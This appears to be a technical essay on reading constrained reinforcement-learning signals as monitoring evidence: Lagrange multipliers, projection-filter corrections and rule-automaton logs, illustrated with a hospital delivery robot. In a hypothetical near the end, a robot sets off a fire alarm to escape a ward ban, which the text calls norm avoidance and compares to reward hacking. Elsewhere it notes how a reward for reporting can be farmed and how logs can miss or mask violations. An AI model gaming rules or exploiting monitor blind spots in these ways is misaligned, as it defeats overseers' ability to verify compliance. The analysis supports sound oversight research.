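When the detour's reward falls to 4, the multiplier doubles from 3 to 6. Every diverted trip now loses twice as much reward, but the robot still enters the ward on 10% of trips, so an inspector who checked only compliance would not notice the change. Neither the movement log nor any of the intervention logs in the earlier examples would record the increased loss.

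In the next rows, $\lambda^*$ changes even though the best behaviour stays the same. Paying the robot in smaller units of the same currency multiplies $\lambda^*$ by ten, and counting each entry as 100 divides it by a hundred. A multiplier is measured in reward per unit of cost, so we can't compare two multipliers unless we know their reward and cost scales.

The last row matters because most people mean an outright ban when they talk about a rule. With a limit of zero, no policy can stay strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition fails. Every multiplier of 3 or more deters the robot equally well and gives $D(\lambda)=7$. An optimal multiplier of 50 could therefore occur whether relaxing the limit would raise the reward by 3 per unit or by 50.

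Even a correct multiplier can be a poor guide to the total reward lost under a rule. Suppose 5% of the robot's trips are urgent, and it knows which ones. Going through the ward yields 20 more reward than the detour on urgent trips and 1 more on all others. If the rule limits ward trips to 10%, the robot takes the ward on every urgent trip and some ordinary ones. Loosening the limit slightly would only allow more ordinary trips through the ward, so the multiplier is 1. If the limit is 4%, the robot has to take the detour on some urgent trips, and the multiplier is 20. Someone who judged conflict by the multiplier would think it had become twenty times worse, but the total loss compared with having no rule rises only from 0.90 to 1.15 per trip.

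A known safe policy can at least provide a ceiling. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove that

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{P^*-J(\bar\pi)}{\xi},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is any policy that stays within the limit by a margin $\xi$. For the robot, always taking the detour earns 7 and stays within the limit by 0.1, so $\lambda^*\le(7.3-7)/0.1=3$. Engineers usually won't know $P^*$, but if they know that no trip can earn more than 10, they can still conclude that $\lambda^*\le 30$. A multiplier of 200 in the training log could then not be the price of the rule, and they should look for another explanation.

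### The right multiplier with the wrong policy

At $\lambda=3$, a trip through the ward is worth $10-3=7$, the same as the detour. Entering on 10% of trips therefore maximises the Lagrangian, but so does entering on all of them. The optimal multiplier doesn't determine how often the robot enters the ward.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example of this problem. An agent moves between three regions. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in the third. Choosing at random between the two available moves at each step solves this task. The optimal multipliers are both 1, and at these values the agent collects the same weighted reward in every region, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian. At any other values, every policy that maximises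 the Lagrangian breaks at least one of the two requirements.

They expect such cases to be widespread. An ordinary reinforcement-learning problem always has an optimal deterministic policy, but a constrained problem often needs a randomised one. When only a randomised policy is optimal, the Lagrangian must have several maximisers, and some of them break the rule or earn less reward than the rule allows.

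Some algorithms avoid the tie by adding an entropy bonus for varied choices. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), for instance, uses a return with such a bonus in its Lagrangian. With a bonus of weight $\tau$, the robot has a single best $p$ for each multiplier, and it enters the ward on 10% of trips when

$$\lambda=3+\tau\ln 9\approx 3+2.2\,\tau.$$

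For $\tau=0.5$ the multiplier is about 4.1. The extra 1.1 offsets the bonus the robot would earn for unpredictability by entering the ward more often, and is unrelated to deliveries.

### One multiplier for each state

A limit on an average has a single multiplier. Some designers want the rule to hold from every state, which gives each state its own constraint and its own multiplier $\lambda(x)$. When there are infinitely many states, these multipliers can't be stored in a list, so Ma and colleagues' Feasible Actor-Critic trains a neural network that takes a state and outputs a multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that using a single multiplier instead applies the same penalty everywhere, which tends to make the policy too cautious in harmless states and not cautious enough in dangerous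 ones.

In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) used state-dependent multipliers for simulated highway driving. In their interpretation, a state's optimal multiplier is zero where the constraint is inactive, finite where the agent is on the boundary of what the constraint allows, and infinite where no action can satisfy the constraint.

The robot illustrates all three if the 10% limit applies separately to each starting situation. On a normal day, the multiplier is 3. At night, a slow lift reduces the ward route's reward to 5, so the robot prefers the detour anyway and the multiplier is 0. When builders have closed the detour, the robot must go through the ward on every trip. It then exceeds the limit by 0.9 whatever the multiplier is, so training raises the multiplier forever.

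Such a map of multipliers could be much more useful than a single value, because it shows where the rule reduces reward and where nobody can obey it. But no finite training run produces an infinite number, so Fischer and colleagues treat a multiplier as infinite when it exceeds a threshold they choose. If each update adds a tenth of the excess cost, the robot's multiplier for the closed detour rises by 0.09 per update. After 33 updates it would be 2.97, almost the same as the correct value for a normal day, and it would take 1,112 updates to exceed a threshold of 100. With a step size ten times smaller, it would take ten times as many.

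The map also doesn't measure how dangerous a place is. If a robot can avoid a staircase without losing any reward, the multiplier near it should be zero, however bad a fall would be.

Learned maps have further problems. Zhang and colleagues report that Feasible Actor-Critic's training oscillated noticeably, and they argue that using a network makes the usual instability of multipliers worse. Raising the multiplier in a hazardous state also raises it in similar states that are safe. When the policy changes, the agent visits different states, so the network can lose the penalties it learned for states that are still hazardous. The multiplier may therefore be low in a dangerous state only because the agent hasn't been there recently, as we would expect if it had learned to stay away.

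Their own method, ALaM, adds a squared penalty for violations and trains the network to predict the target

$$\max\{\lambda(x)+\rho F(x),\,0\},$$

where $F(x)$ is positive if the policy will break the rule from state $x$, and $\rho$ is the weight of the squared penalty. They report more stable training and multipliers that are well calibrated for identifying risk. The target is also the weight that the policy effectively faces during training. With $\lambda=2$, $\rho=10$ and $F=0.3$, the effective weight is 5, so a log of $\lambda$ alone would understate the pressure on the policy until the violations had disappeared.

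*EigenSafe* (2025), a method for learning how likely a system is to stay safe, calls in theory for a multiplier that depends on both state and action. Its implementation uses a single number, which grew large enough during training to enforce the constraints. That is enough to make an agent comply, but the number may be well above the rate at which reward would rise if the constraint were loosened, as in the robot's outright ban.

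### The multiplier inside a projection filter

A filter that executes the permitted action closest to the proposal also solves a constrained problem, at every step, and this problem has a multiplier too. Suppose the rule is linear, so that it permits an action $\tilde u$ if $a^\top\tilde u\le b$ for some vector $a$ and number $b$. The filter minimises $\tfrac12\lVert\tilde u-u\rVert^2$ under this rule, where $u$ is the proposal. The Lagrangian is

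$$\tfrac12\lVert\tilde u-u\rVert^2+\lambda\,(a^\top\tilde u-b).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\tilde u$ to zero gives $\tilde u=u-\lambda a$, so

$$\lVert\tilde u-u\rVert=\lambda\,\lVert a\rVert.$$

The size of the correction equals the multiplier times the length of the constraint vector. If the proposal breaks the rule, $\lambda=(a^\top u-b)/\lVert a\rVert^2$. If it doesn't, the multiplier and the correction are both zero by complementary slackness. For a curved boundary, the size of the correction equals the multiplier times the length of the constraint's gradient at the executed action.

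In the earlier example, the speed limit is 1 and the proposal is $(1.5,\,0.2)$ for the forward and turning speeds. With $a=(1,0)$ and $b=1$, the multiplier and the correction are both 0.5. If an engineer writes the same limit as "ten times the forward speed must be at most 10", the multiplier falls to 0.05, but the correction is still 0.5. The size of the correction is better to log because it doesn't depend on how the engineer writes the rule.

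When several rules apply at once, the correction is the sum of the vectors $\lambda_i a_i$, which can partly cancel. For example, suppose two rules have vectors $(1,0)$ and $(-0.8,\,0.6)$, both with $b=0$, and the proposal is $(0.2,\,0.6)$. The filter executes $(0,0)$ and both multipliers are 1, but the correction has a length of only 0.63.

A filter's multiplier measures proposal conflict, not the reward lost to the rule. The filter minimises the distance to the policy's proposal and takes no account of reward, so its multiplier is the marginal effect of the rule on that distance. If an agent proposes a forward speed of 1.5 because of action aliasing, the multiplier is 0.5 even if the extra speed adds no reward. The multiplier is zero for an agent that has learned to propose only permitted actions, even if the rule reduces its reward by 3 units per trip.

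The filter computes its multiplier afresh for each action, so nothing carries over from earlier violations. This gives it a practical advantage over the multiplier in constrained training.

### What a training curve adds up

Constrained training doesn't know $\lambda^*$ and has to search for it. After each batch of experience with average cost $\hat J_{c}$, the standard update is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_{c,k}-d)\},$$

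where $\eta$ is the step size. If the multiplier never hits zero, it is equal to its starting value plus $\eta$ times the sum of all past overspending, with underspending counted as negative. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory of this deficit. The slope of the curve is the latest overspend, so it adds nothing to a plot of the cost. Any information about price has to come from the level.

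The multiplier's level can approach a shadow price because the policy responds to it. The multiplier stops moving only when the cost equals the limit, and the robot stops changing its behaviour only when another ward trip would add no more reward than penalty. If the policy is fixed, the level has no such meaning, because the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$ and the multiplier that penalises the policy most heavily is either zero or the highest value allowed. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a bang-bang response. A value such as 3 then appears only because the updates are gradual.

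In one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' simulations, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it had no other source of reward. Every optimal multiplier was zero, because the agent had no reward to give up and exceeded all four requirements. The running multipliers were above zero, and they were higher for the requirements that were harder to meet, because the agent moved towards a region only when the multiplier for that region had risen. The log was therefore a reasonable record of how difficult each requirement was, but not of how much reward was lost.

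An outright ban sets the limit on violations at zero. The number of violations can't fall below that limit, so the multiplier can only rise or stay level. A robot that made all its ward entries in the first week of training therefore has the same multiplier as one that spread the same number evenly over training up to yesterday. An engineer has to look at the multiplier's recent slope to find out whether the robot still breaks the rule.

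A multiplier can also stay at zero despite a conflict if the policy never tries breaking the rule. Suppose the robot's first policy happens to take the detour on every trip, so the robot never learns that going through the ward earns more reward. Its cost is always below the limit, so the multiplier stays at zero although the price of the rule is 3.

### Lag and oscillation

Suppose the multiplier starts at zero with a step size of 0.1, and the robot switches immediately to whichever route is best at the current multiplier. At first it enters the ward on every trip, so the multiplier rises by 0.09 per update and passes 3 after 34 updates. From then on, the multiplier stays between about 2.99 and 3.08, and the robot enters the ward during one update in ten. For a second robot, whose detour has a reward of 4 instead of 7, the multiplier takes 67 updates to pass 6. The two robots' logs are identical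 for the first 34 updates, even though the second robot loses twice as much reward by taking the detour.

Policies don't normally switch at once, which adds a second delay. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran their three-region example with a standard method that adjusts the policy and the multiplier in small steps. One of the multipliers rose above 1, the value at which the agent should change its behaviour, after about 382,000 rounds of experience, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept rising during those roughly 8,000 rounds, so it overshot, and the agent spent longer in violation than if it had switched immediately.

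This kind of delay produces oscillation. Suppose the robot's $p$ depends on one score through the logistic function, and both the score and the multiplier follow their exact gradients in very small steps. If the multiplier starts at zero while the robot uses the ward on half its trips, the multiplier ends up swinging between 0 and 6 forever, and $p$ swings above and below 10%. When the detour earns 4, the multiplier swings between 0 and 12, so a single reading of 4 could come from either robot.

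The averages are much steadier. Over a full cycle, the multiplier averages exactly 3 for the first robot and 6 for the second, and the share of ward trips averages exactly 10% for both. Real training is noisier and many algorithms damp the swings, so I wouldn't expect such neat numbers from a neural network. But the theory also supports using averages. Ding and colleagues' convergence theorem bounds the average loss of return and the average violation over $T$ updates, and both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the last policy or multiplier is close to optimal.

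Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the violations that agents commit during training to this oscillation and overshoot. They treat training as a control problem. The standard update resembles a controller that reacts only to the accumulated error, known as integral control. They add a term for the current error and one for its rate of change:

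$$\lambda=\max\{0,\ K_P\,e+I+K_D\,\dot e\},$$

where $e$ is the excess cost, $\dot e$ its rate of change, $I$ the accumulated error multiplied by its own weight, and $K_P$ and $K_D$ the weights of the added terms. The added terms damp the swings, and the method set a new state of the art on a benchmark called Safety Gym.

Later results are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found that it did not perform significantly differently from the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning, and that none of the Lagrangian methods converged on one task with a robot arm. Zhang and colleagues write that PID control often fails to beat the ordinary update in practice and adds settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposed a controller that also estimates disturbances and includes both the ordinary and PID updates as special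 cases.

The choice of controller affects how to interpret the log. *Saute RL* used weights of 0.1 for the current error and 0.01 for the accumulated error on one of its tasks. If the cost exceeds the limit by 10 for a single update, the current error adds 1 to the multiplier and the accumulated error adds 0.1. When the cost returns to the limit, the 1 disappears but the 0.1 remains. A spike in the multiplier may therefore reflect one bad batch. Once training settles, the error and its rate of change are close to zero and only the accumulated term $I$ remains, so engineers who want to estimate the shadow price should log $I$ separately.

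A smooth multiplier wouldn't guarantee consistent behaviour across episodes either, because the limit applies to an average. In *Saute RL*'s task with a simulated car, agents trained with PID control averaged a safety cost of 13.7 per episode during training, but a tenth of the episodes had a cost of 48 or more. The multiplier is adjusted using the average, so it would change in the same way if every episode had a cost of 13.7.

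### Scales and caps

The optimal multiplier depends on the scale of the rewards, so a step size that suits one task can be far too small or too large for another. With rewards ten times as large and the same step size of 0.1, the robot's multiplier would need 334 updates to reach its optimal value instead of 34. Stooke and colleagues also introduced a way to make the updates insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost, mainly to make tuning easier. To compare conflict between tasks, one could convert the multiplier into a share of the return. In the basic robot example, $\lambda^*$ times the number of trips diverted is $3\times 0.9=2.7$, or 27% of the 10 units the robot would earn without the rule. In general, this product is only an upper limit on the loss. For the urgent trips with a 4% limit, it would be $20\times0.96=19.2$, while the true loss is 1.15.

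Many systems also cap the multiplier. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, show how much a sensible cap can vary. They trained a network to imitate a cautious agent, froze it, and let it adapt to new tasks using only its record of recent events. During deployment, a multiplier shifts the network's action probabilities away from costly actions:

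$$\pi_\lambda(a)\propto\pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda\hat c(a)},$$

where $\hat c(a)$ is the predicted immediate cost, scaled to the typical variation of costs in that environment. The multiplier starts at zero and rises after each episode that exceeds its cost budget.

The multiplier's cap in each environment was the largest tested value up to which the average return stayed above 75% of its level without a multiplier. The caps were 1 for a grid world, 10 for a simulated car and a half-cheetah, and 30 for a simple navigating robot and a four-legged "ant". The step size equaled the cap, so when an episode exceeds its budget by 3 units, the multiplier rises by 0.2 in the grid world and by 6 for the ant. This thirtyfold difference between their raw curves comes entirely from the settings. As a share of the cap, the multipliers in all the environments were much more alike, with average peaks between 25%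 and 46%.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the adjusted policy is the best compromise between keeping predicted costs low and staying close to the frozen policy. Their multiplier therefore compares the rule with what the policy would otherwise do, like the multiplier of a projection filter. It doesn't measure the reward that relaxing the rule would gain.

Their results also show that a larger multiplier doesn't always mean less harm. They prove that, for a fixed history, raising the multiplier never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. Actual costs can still rise because different actions lead to different situations later. For the ant, the multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised the average excess from 1.56 to 2.23.

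The scale problem is probably worst in language models. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, uses one learned model to score an answer's helpfulness and another to score its harmfulness, and a multiplier sets the weight of the harm score. Both models learn from human comparisons, so their scores have no natural unit. If developers divided every harm score and the harm limit by ten, the optimal multiplier would be ten times as large and the best policy would be the same. A published curve showing the multiplier rising from 1 to 10 would be hard to interpret without the scales of both scores, and comparing two companies' multipliers would mean very little.

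### Several rules, and rules nobody can obey

With more than one rule, a single multiplier may not show how much its rule reduces the robot's reward. Suppose the hospital has one rule that limits ward entries to 10% of trips and another that limits use of the ward's only door to 10%. The two rules forbid the same thing. Any two multipliers that add up to 3 are optimal, so if both start at zero and rise together, each will settle around 1.5. An engineer who looked at only one of the multipliers would think its rule reduces the reward half as much as it does. If the engineer deleted one rule, the robot would gain no reward and the other rule's multiplier would rise to 3.

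Rules that only partly overlap also cause problems during training. In *LOCU*, Lim and Yoo (2026) explain that the updates for different constraints can cancel out, which weakens their effect on the policy, or reinforce each other, which destabilises the multipliers. They add that results become more sensitive to the multipliers' starting values as the number of constraints grows. A swing in one rule's multiplier may therefore come from another rule.

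A multiplier that keeps rising may mean that the policy is slow to learn or that no policy can comply, as with the closed detour. If engineers know a policy that complies with room to spare, they know that compliance is possible, and the ceiling from Ding and colleagues' bound can help. If they don't know one, they could drop the reward and train an agent only to minimise the cost. If even that agent exceeds the limit, the rule is probably too strict for the environment or for the learning algorithm.

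A cap on the multiplier makes this case easy to miss. With the detour closed and a cap of 10, the robot's multiplier rises to 10 and stays there, as if it had converged. The cost curve shows that it hasn't, because the cost would then equal the limit, and this robot's cost is still ten times the limit.

Two rules can also be easy to obey separately but impossible to obey together. Suppose the hospital keeps the 10% limit on ward entries but also requires at least 20% of deliveries to be express deliveries, which are only possible through the ward. If the robot settles at 15%, it breaks both rules by 5 percentage points, and both multipliers rise at the same rate forever. The difference between them stays at 3, so the net penalty on a ward trip and the robot's behaviour don't change. The conflict is between the two rules, although the rising multipliers would look like evidence of a severe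 and worsening conflict between the robot and its rules. If the hospital withdrew the express requirement, the multiplier for ward entries would eventually fall back to 3.

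## What does a log of automaton states show that the other signals do not?

A Lagrange multiplier adds up costs regardless of their order. If each entry into the ward has a cost of 1, the total is the same whether the delivery robot reports the entry before its next delivery, after it, or never. A log of automaton states can record the order of these events, which the reporting rule depends on.

### From a rule to an automaton

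To turn a rule into an automaton, the designer first lists the events that matter to the rule. For the reporting rule, these are entering the ward, sending a report and making a delivery. The designer then works out what the rule still requires after each possible history of events. Histories that leave the same requirements can share a state.

Three states are enough to track this rule. In the first, the robot only has to report any future entry before its next delivery. An entry leads to the second state, in which the robot also must not deliver until it has reported. Another entry before the report adds no further requirement, so "enter, enter" shares a state with "enter". A report leads back to the first state. A delivery before the report breaks the rule and leads to the third state, which is permanent because no later event can undo the violation.

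| Current state | Robot enters | Robot reports | Robot delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Report owed | Clear | Clear |
| Report owed | Report owed | Clear | Breached |
| Breached | Breached | Breached | Breached |

Some monitoring software derives the states as it runs. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli describe one such system, the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025). After each event, an RML monitor replaces the rule with the part that still applies. One of their rules requires event *a*, then event *b* with a number attached, then *c* if the number is above 2 and *d* otherwise. After *a* and then *b* with the number 3, the remaining rule is "*c*".

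The log depends on how the labelling function, which produces the events, is defined. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) defines it on states, so a label describes the robot's current situation. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines it on a state, an action and the next state, so a label can also describe a change. Suppose the robot reports from inside the ward and needs five more steps to leave. If the label is "in the ward", the next step puts the robot back in *report owed*, and its next delivery is a breach. If the label is "entered the ward", the steps out of the ward do not put it back in *report owed*.

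During a run, the automaton moves in step with the environment. The robot acts, the environment changes, the labelling function $L$ produces a set of events, and the automaton follows the matching transition:

$$u_{t+1}=\delta\big(u_t,\,L(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big),$$

where $u_t$ is the automaton's state and $\delta$ is its transition table. Because $L$ produces a set, two events can fall in the same step. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues require that at most one transition condition holds for any set of events, so the designer has to decide what a step with both a report and a delivery means. If the system takes readings only once a minute, such ties could be common, and the number of breaches in the log would depend on this decision.

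### Two runs with the same counts

The following two runs contain the same three events.

| Run | Events | States |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | Enter, report, deliver | Clear, report owed, clear, clear |
| Not repaired | Enter, deliver, report | Clear, report owed, breached, breached |

Both runs have one entry, one report and one delivery, so counting these events cannot distinguish the runs. With a cost of 1 per entry, both runs change the multiplier by the same amount. A shield that checks only for ward entries would have blocked the entry in both runs or in neither. The automaton state logs, however, differ from the second event onwards.

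A designer could also constrain how often the automaton moves from *report owed* to *breached*. That constraint's multiplier would respond to unreported entries, but only because the automaton identifies them.

The state log also distinguishes breaking the ban on entering from failing to report an entry. Suppose one robot enters the ward 50 times and reports every entry in time, while another enters twice and never reports. The first robot looks 25 times worse if we only count entries, but the state log shows that it repaired every violation by reporting it, while the second robot repaired none.

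The states don't always show how many entries occurred, though. A second entry while a report is outstanding doesn't change the automaton's state, so engineers who want that count need to log the events as well.

### Monitors that pay rewards

If the policy doesn't receive a monitor automaton's state, engineers can switch the monitor off without changing what the robot learns. With a reward machine, the logged transitions also determine the robot's reward, so the robot learns from them.

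This can create behaviour that looks like conflict. Suppose a designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for every move from *report owed* to *clear*, to encourage reporting. The robot can then collect reward by repeatedly entering the ward and reporting. In a monitor's log, this pattern would suggest that something about the ward route attracts the robot, but in this reward machine's log, the reward for reporting may be the whole explanation.

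Parac and colleagues avoid this problem with potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives each automaton state a value $\Phi$, and the robot receives a reward of $\gamma\Phi(u')-\Phi(u)$ for moving from $u$ to $u'$. Let $\Phi$ be 1 for *clear* and 0 for *report owed*, with $\gamma=0.9$. Entering gives a reward of −1. Reporting on the next step gives 0.9, which is discounted to 0.81 at the time of entry, so the total is −0.19. Staying clear for two steps gives −0.1 each time, which also totals −0.19 after discounting, so the robot gains nothing from repeating the loop.

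Giving the policy the automaton's state can also affect whether it learns the task. Donnelly and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent had to visit letters in a set order. As in the office with the coffee machine, the agent's position alone doesn't determine whether a move earns a reward. Agents that received the automaton's state learned to succeed every time within 1,000 training episodes, with or without intermediate rewards. Agents trained with an earlier system, which didn't give them that state, did not learn the task reliably.

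A robot with no access to the automaton's state may therefore break a rule that it would have followed with better information. Suppose a report reduces the robot's reward by 1, a breach reduces it by 3, and a report is due before 10% of deliveries. With access to the state, the robot reports whenever a report is due, because losing 1 is better than losing 3. Without access, it can only choose between reporting before every delivery, which loses 1 per delivery, and never reporting, which loses 0.3 per delivery on average. It never reports, so the log records a breach after every ward entry. The robot breaks the rule because it lacks a memory, although the log makes it look as if the robot disregards the duty completely.

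### Separate records for norms and violations

Some systems calculate compliance outside the learning algorithm and keep it separate from the reward. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) represents the rules of a social setting as an institution, a collection of norms with the roles, actions and objects they refer to. A simulated robot, Robby, has to pick up a pack of batteries in a shop and then pay at the cash register. At each step, a program checks Robby's history against every norm and marks the norm as fulfilled, violated or, if it is neither so far, neutral. A second function turns changes in these norm states into rewards.

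Tomic and colleagues first rewarded Robby only when it fulfilled all norms. Robby learned to buy the batteries in a shop with 3 items, but with 13 items only one of ten training runs succeeded. When the researchers removed details of irrelevant objects, which cut the policy's inputs from 162 numbers to 39, almost all runs came close to the best possible behaviour.

They then added a requirement to leave through the door after paying and gave Robby a separate reward for each norm when it changed from neutral to fulfilled. These rewards stopped after any violation, because otherwise Robby could break one norm about order and still collect the rewards for the rest. Robby's results now improved steadily even with all 162 inputs, although 4 million steps were not enough for every run to approach the best behaviour. The task had become harder, so the improvement probably came from the more detailed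 feedback.

A variant that ended the episode at the first violation did slightly better. Robby normally lost 0.0001 of reward per step for up to 2,000 steps, so an early violation could have spared it a loss of up to 0.2, but the researchers still deducted the penalty for the steps it skipped.

The failures with 13 items are little evidence of conflict between Robby's goals and the norms. Robby earned nothing for taking the batteries without paying, since all its positive rewards came from following the norms. A log of these runs could contain many norm violations, but they would reflect a failure to learn. Unlike a single reward for full compliance, norm states record which norm was violated and when, but they don't record why.

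In another experiment, Tomic and colleagues trained a buyer and a seller together, and one norm required payment and receipt to happen at the same time. If the buyer pays and the seller does nothing, the norm remains unfulfilled, but its state doesn't show which robot is at fault. Engineers would need to look at each robot's actions.

Neufeld's norm-guided agent, described in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), also learns to predict violations. The environment labels each state, and "counts as" rules determine whether the labels amount to a violation. For example, crossing a particular doorway might count as entering the ward. The agent learns to maximise its reward but gives priority to compliance.

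For this purpose, the agent has a value function for violations, separate from the one for reward. In its simplest form, it satisfies

$$Q_V(s,a)=v(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q_V(s',a')\big],$$

where $v(s,a)$ is 1 if the action causes a violation and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the agent's next action. The agent first narrows its choice to the actions with the lowest $Q_V$ and then picks the one with the highest reward value among them.

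The two functions could reveal a conflict that never appears in the robot's behaviour. In the hospital example, the ward route has a reward value of 10 and a violation value of 1, while the detour has values of 7 and 0. The robot takes the detour, so the automaton stays in *clear* and a shield would have nothing to block, but the difference between 10 and 7 shows how much reward the robot gives up. If the robot instead learned a single value with a penalty of 5 per violation, the ward route would have a value of 5, the same as a route with a reward of 5 and no violations.

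The reward estimate may be poor if the robot has rarely tried the ward, as with the Q-learning robot behind a perfect shield. Estimation errors also affect the strict ordering, because an error of 0.001 in the violation values can outweigh any difference in reward.

Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, extends Neufeld's agent with a component that weighs arguments from several stakeholders, such as the user and the manufacturer, to decide whether a norm applies in the current situation. In his experiments with simulated taxis, Alcaraz tracks reward and violations as separate curves during training. Whether such a log records a violation depends on a judgement about context as well as on what the agent did, so engineers would also need to record the reason for each judgement.

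### Rules that need a counter

The three-state automaton can't enforce a rule that requires one report for each entry. In the sequence *enter, enter, report, deliver*, it returns to *clear* after the report, although one entry is still unreported. A designer can add states for two or more outstanding reports, but no finite automaton can count an unlimited number of them.

RML monitors can count because they store variables. A single rule can add 1 to a counter at each entry, subtract 1 at each report and signal a breach if the robot delivers while the counter is above zero. Donnelly and colleagues demonstrate a similar ability with a task in which the agent sees a number $N$, then has to visit B, C, and finally D exactly $N$ times. Their agents learned the task for every $N$ from 1 to 10.

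The researchers compared RML with counting reward automata, an earlier kind of reward machine with counters. Agents using these automata failed for every $N$ above 3 because the researchers had deliberately defined the automata's inputs only up to 3. For smaller $N$, agents using a faster version of the earlier method learned more quickly than agents using RML. RML's advantage in this experiment is therefore that the designer doesn't have to list every number in advance.

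A monitor with an unlimited counter has infinitely many states, so an agent that stores a separate value for each state has no guarantee of learning the best policy. Donnelly and colleagues avoided the problem by using tasks with finitely many monitor states. For the delivery robot, an automaton that counts up to 20 outstanding reports would probably be enough, because a robot that has that many outstanding already needs attention.

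### Events without preferences

If a shield sends the robot on the detour every time, a monitor of executed actions can't detect that the robot would have gone into the ward. The automaton stays in *clear* whether the robot proposed the ward on every trip or on none.

Engineers can record these proposals by feeding them to a second copy of the automaton. Since the proposed actions haven't happened, they also need to predict which event each one would cause. This is easy when the action is "take the ward route" but much harder when it is a small change in steering.

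The copy also has to restart from the real automaton's state at every step. Suppose the robot proposes entering the ward, the shield sends it on the detour, and the robot delivers its parcel. Without restarts, the copy moves to *report owed* after the proposal and to *breached* after the delivery, because the robot did not report an entry, even though it never entered the ward. With a restart at each step, the copy records one proposed entry and no breach.

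Even without a shield, a restarted copy can flag a proposal to deliver while a report is outstanding and accept the same proposal at other times. A shield built from the same automaton would block exactly the flagged proposals. However, the copy records only what the robot would do next, not the robot's expected reward.

A robot can avoid a rule by changing whether it applies, and even a complete log of proposals and events can fail to show this. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. Suppose the hospital bans the robot from the ward except during a fire alarm, and the robot learns to set off the alarm before taking the short route. The automaton correctly records no violation. Engineers could detect the avoidance only if the log also included the exceptions that applied and the events that triggered them.

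### False breaches and hidden ones

Even an accurate sensor can put many false events in the log. Parac and colleagues give an example from the simulated office, where 2 of the 108 positions have a coffee machine. A sensor detects a coffee machine 99% of the time when there is one and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there isn't. If the agent is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that a detection is real is

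$$\frac{0.99\times\frac{2}{108}}{0.99\times\frac{2}{108}+0.01\times\frac{106}{108}}\approx 0.65.$$

About a third of the detections are false, even though the sensor is right 99% of the time, because the agent spends most of its time away from the coffee machines. For a ward sensor with the same accuracy, the share of false detections depends on how often the robot enters the ward.

| Steps with a real entry | Detections that are real |
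|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

More obedient robots have a larger share of false ward entries in their logs. A robot that never enters the ward has an 87% chance of at least one false entry in 200 steps. The robot has no reason to report an entry that didn't happen, so its next delivery after a false entry moves the automaton to *breached*.

Errors can also hide a real breach. Suppose the robot enters the ward and delivers 20 steps later without reporting. If the sensor falsely detects a report on 1% of steps, there is an 18% chance that the log wrongly shows the duty as met before the delivery. This chance rises the longer the duty is outstanding.

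One remedy is to keep a probability for each automaton state. In the office example, after the coffee sensor fires, the automaton has a 65% probability of being in *has coffee* and a 35% probability of being in *no coffee yet*. For a hospital robot that enters the ward on 1% of steps, a detected entry followed by a delivery known to have happened would give a 50% probability of a breach instead of a definite breach.

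But this calculation requires knowing how often the robot enters the ward, which is part of what engineers use the log to find out. If they assume 10% when the true figure is 1%, they will treat each detection as 92% certain when the correct figure is 50%. Parac and colleagues estimate these frequencies from how often each event occurs in the environment, but the frequencies can change as a policy learns to visit some places more often than others.

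The method also assumes that each event's probability depends only on its own sensor's reading at that step. A camera that mistakes the same corridor for the ward every day would violate this assumption, and its repeated detections would make a false conclusion look more certain.

Parać and colleagues (2024) measured how much sensor noise agents could tolerate when they had to learn the reward machine as well as the task. They set the probability that a detection was real to 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. When only the sensors for a task's first step were noisy, the agents often did about as well as agents with a handcrafted machine. The exceptions were the noisiest setting of one task and the two noisiest settings of the hardest task. When all the sensors were noisy, even the simplest task did not finish within 24 hours at a probability of 0.5, and the practical limit was about 0.75.

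They also tried a simpler approach, which treated an event as real whenever its probability exceeded a threshold. When each detection had a 0.8 probability of being real, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 made learning impossible because no detection was certain enough to count and the automaton could never register an event. An automaton for the reporting rule would then remain in *clear* forever, and its log would look like perfect compliance.

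The threshold of 0.7 isn't necessarily safe for a compliance log either. If accepted detections are real with a probability of 0.8, one in five should be false. An agent may still complete its task after such an error because it can try again, but each error could appear in the log as a false breach.

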